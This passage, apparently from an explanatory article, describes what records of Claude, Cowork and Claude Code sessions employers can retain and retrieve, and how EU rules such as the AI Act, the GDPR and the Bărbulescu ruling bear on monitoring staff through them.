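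Telemetry can also reveal sensitive information, even without content. Cowork's events always include the email address on the user's Claude account and the paths of the folders they have connected. A folder name could disclose a medical problem or a planned redundancy. Some older versions of Claude Desktop also send prompts and replies unless an administrator turns this off.

Anthropic's conversation retention setting applies to the whole organisation, so a company can't easily set different periods for different staff. An Anthropic training course gives the example of an invented company whose payments team needs a shorter period than everyone else would like. The company adopts the shorter period for all staff and copies whatever it must keep into its own archive. An employer that does this may keep employees' work for longer than the period they see in the settings.

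Employees' ability to delete records depends on where the agent ran. If they delete a Cowork session that ran in Anthropic's cloud, their employer can no longer retrieve it from Anthropic. If the session ran on their own computer, deleting the local transcript doesn't remove Anthropic's copy, which their employer can normally retrieve for six years. The same is true of a chat deleted in Claude's add-in for Excel or Word.

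The employer may also see more of a run than the person who started it. Claude Code might show a developer only that it called Slack three times, while the compliance record contains the messages it read. The developer could find the same details in a local transcript, but Claude Code deletes it after 30 days by default. If a manager asks about the run more than two months later, the manager may have the full record when the developer can only try to remember the summary.

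Unlike an investigator who reads only the transcript, the employee can watch the screen, including images the transcript leaves out, and knows what they meant by an ambiguous request. The investigator might blame the employee for something the agent did on its own, so the approval events are worth keeping for the employee's sake too.

Some companies pass the records to other software for automatic analysis. Above Security, one of the services on Anthropic's list, feeds Claude chats, Cowork and Claude Code sessions into a system that investigates risks from a company's own staff. Under the AI Act, AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour is a high-risk use, so a tool that evaluates employees by their agent sessions could fall under the logging rules even where the agent doesn't. Employers would then have to tell workers about the tool before using it.

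European human rights law limits secret monitoring. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read an engineer's private messages on a work account. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that Romania had failed to protect his privacy, partly because the Romanian courts hadn't established whether the company had warned him about the nature and extent of the monitoring. An employer that collects agent transcripts would be wise to tell staff what it records, how long it keeps the records and who can read them.

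Anthropic logs each use of the Compliance API, so companies can check on the investigators who use it. Each log entry identifies the access key, so if several investigators share a key, the company needs another record to establish which of them used it.

The GDPR's right of access also lets employees in the EU ask their employer for their personal data in these records. This may work better than asking the AI company, because the employer usually decides how work data is used and can already retrieve it. The data they receive could include tool calls that the agent's display showed only as a count.
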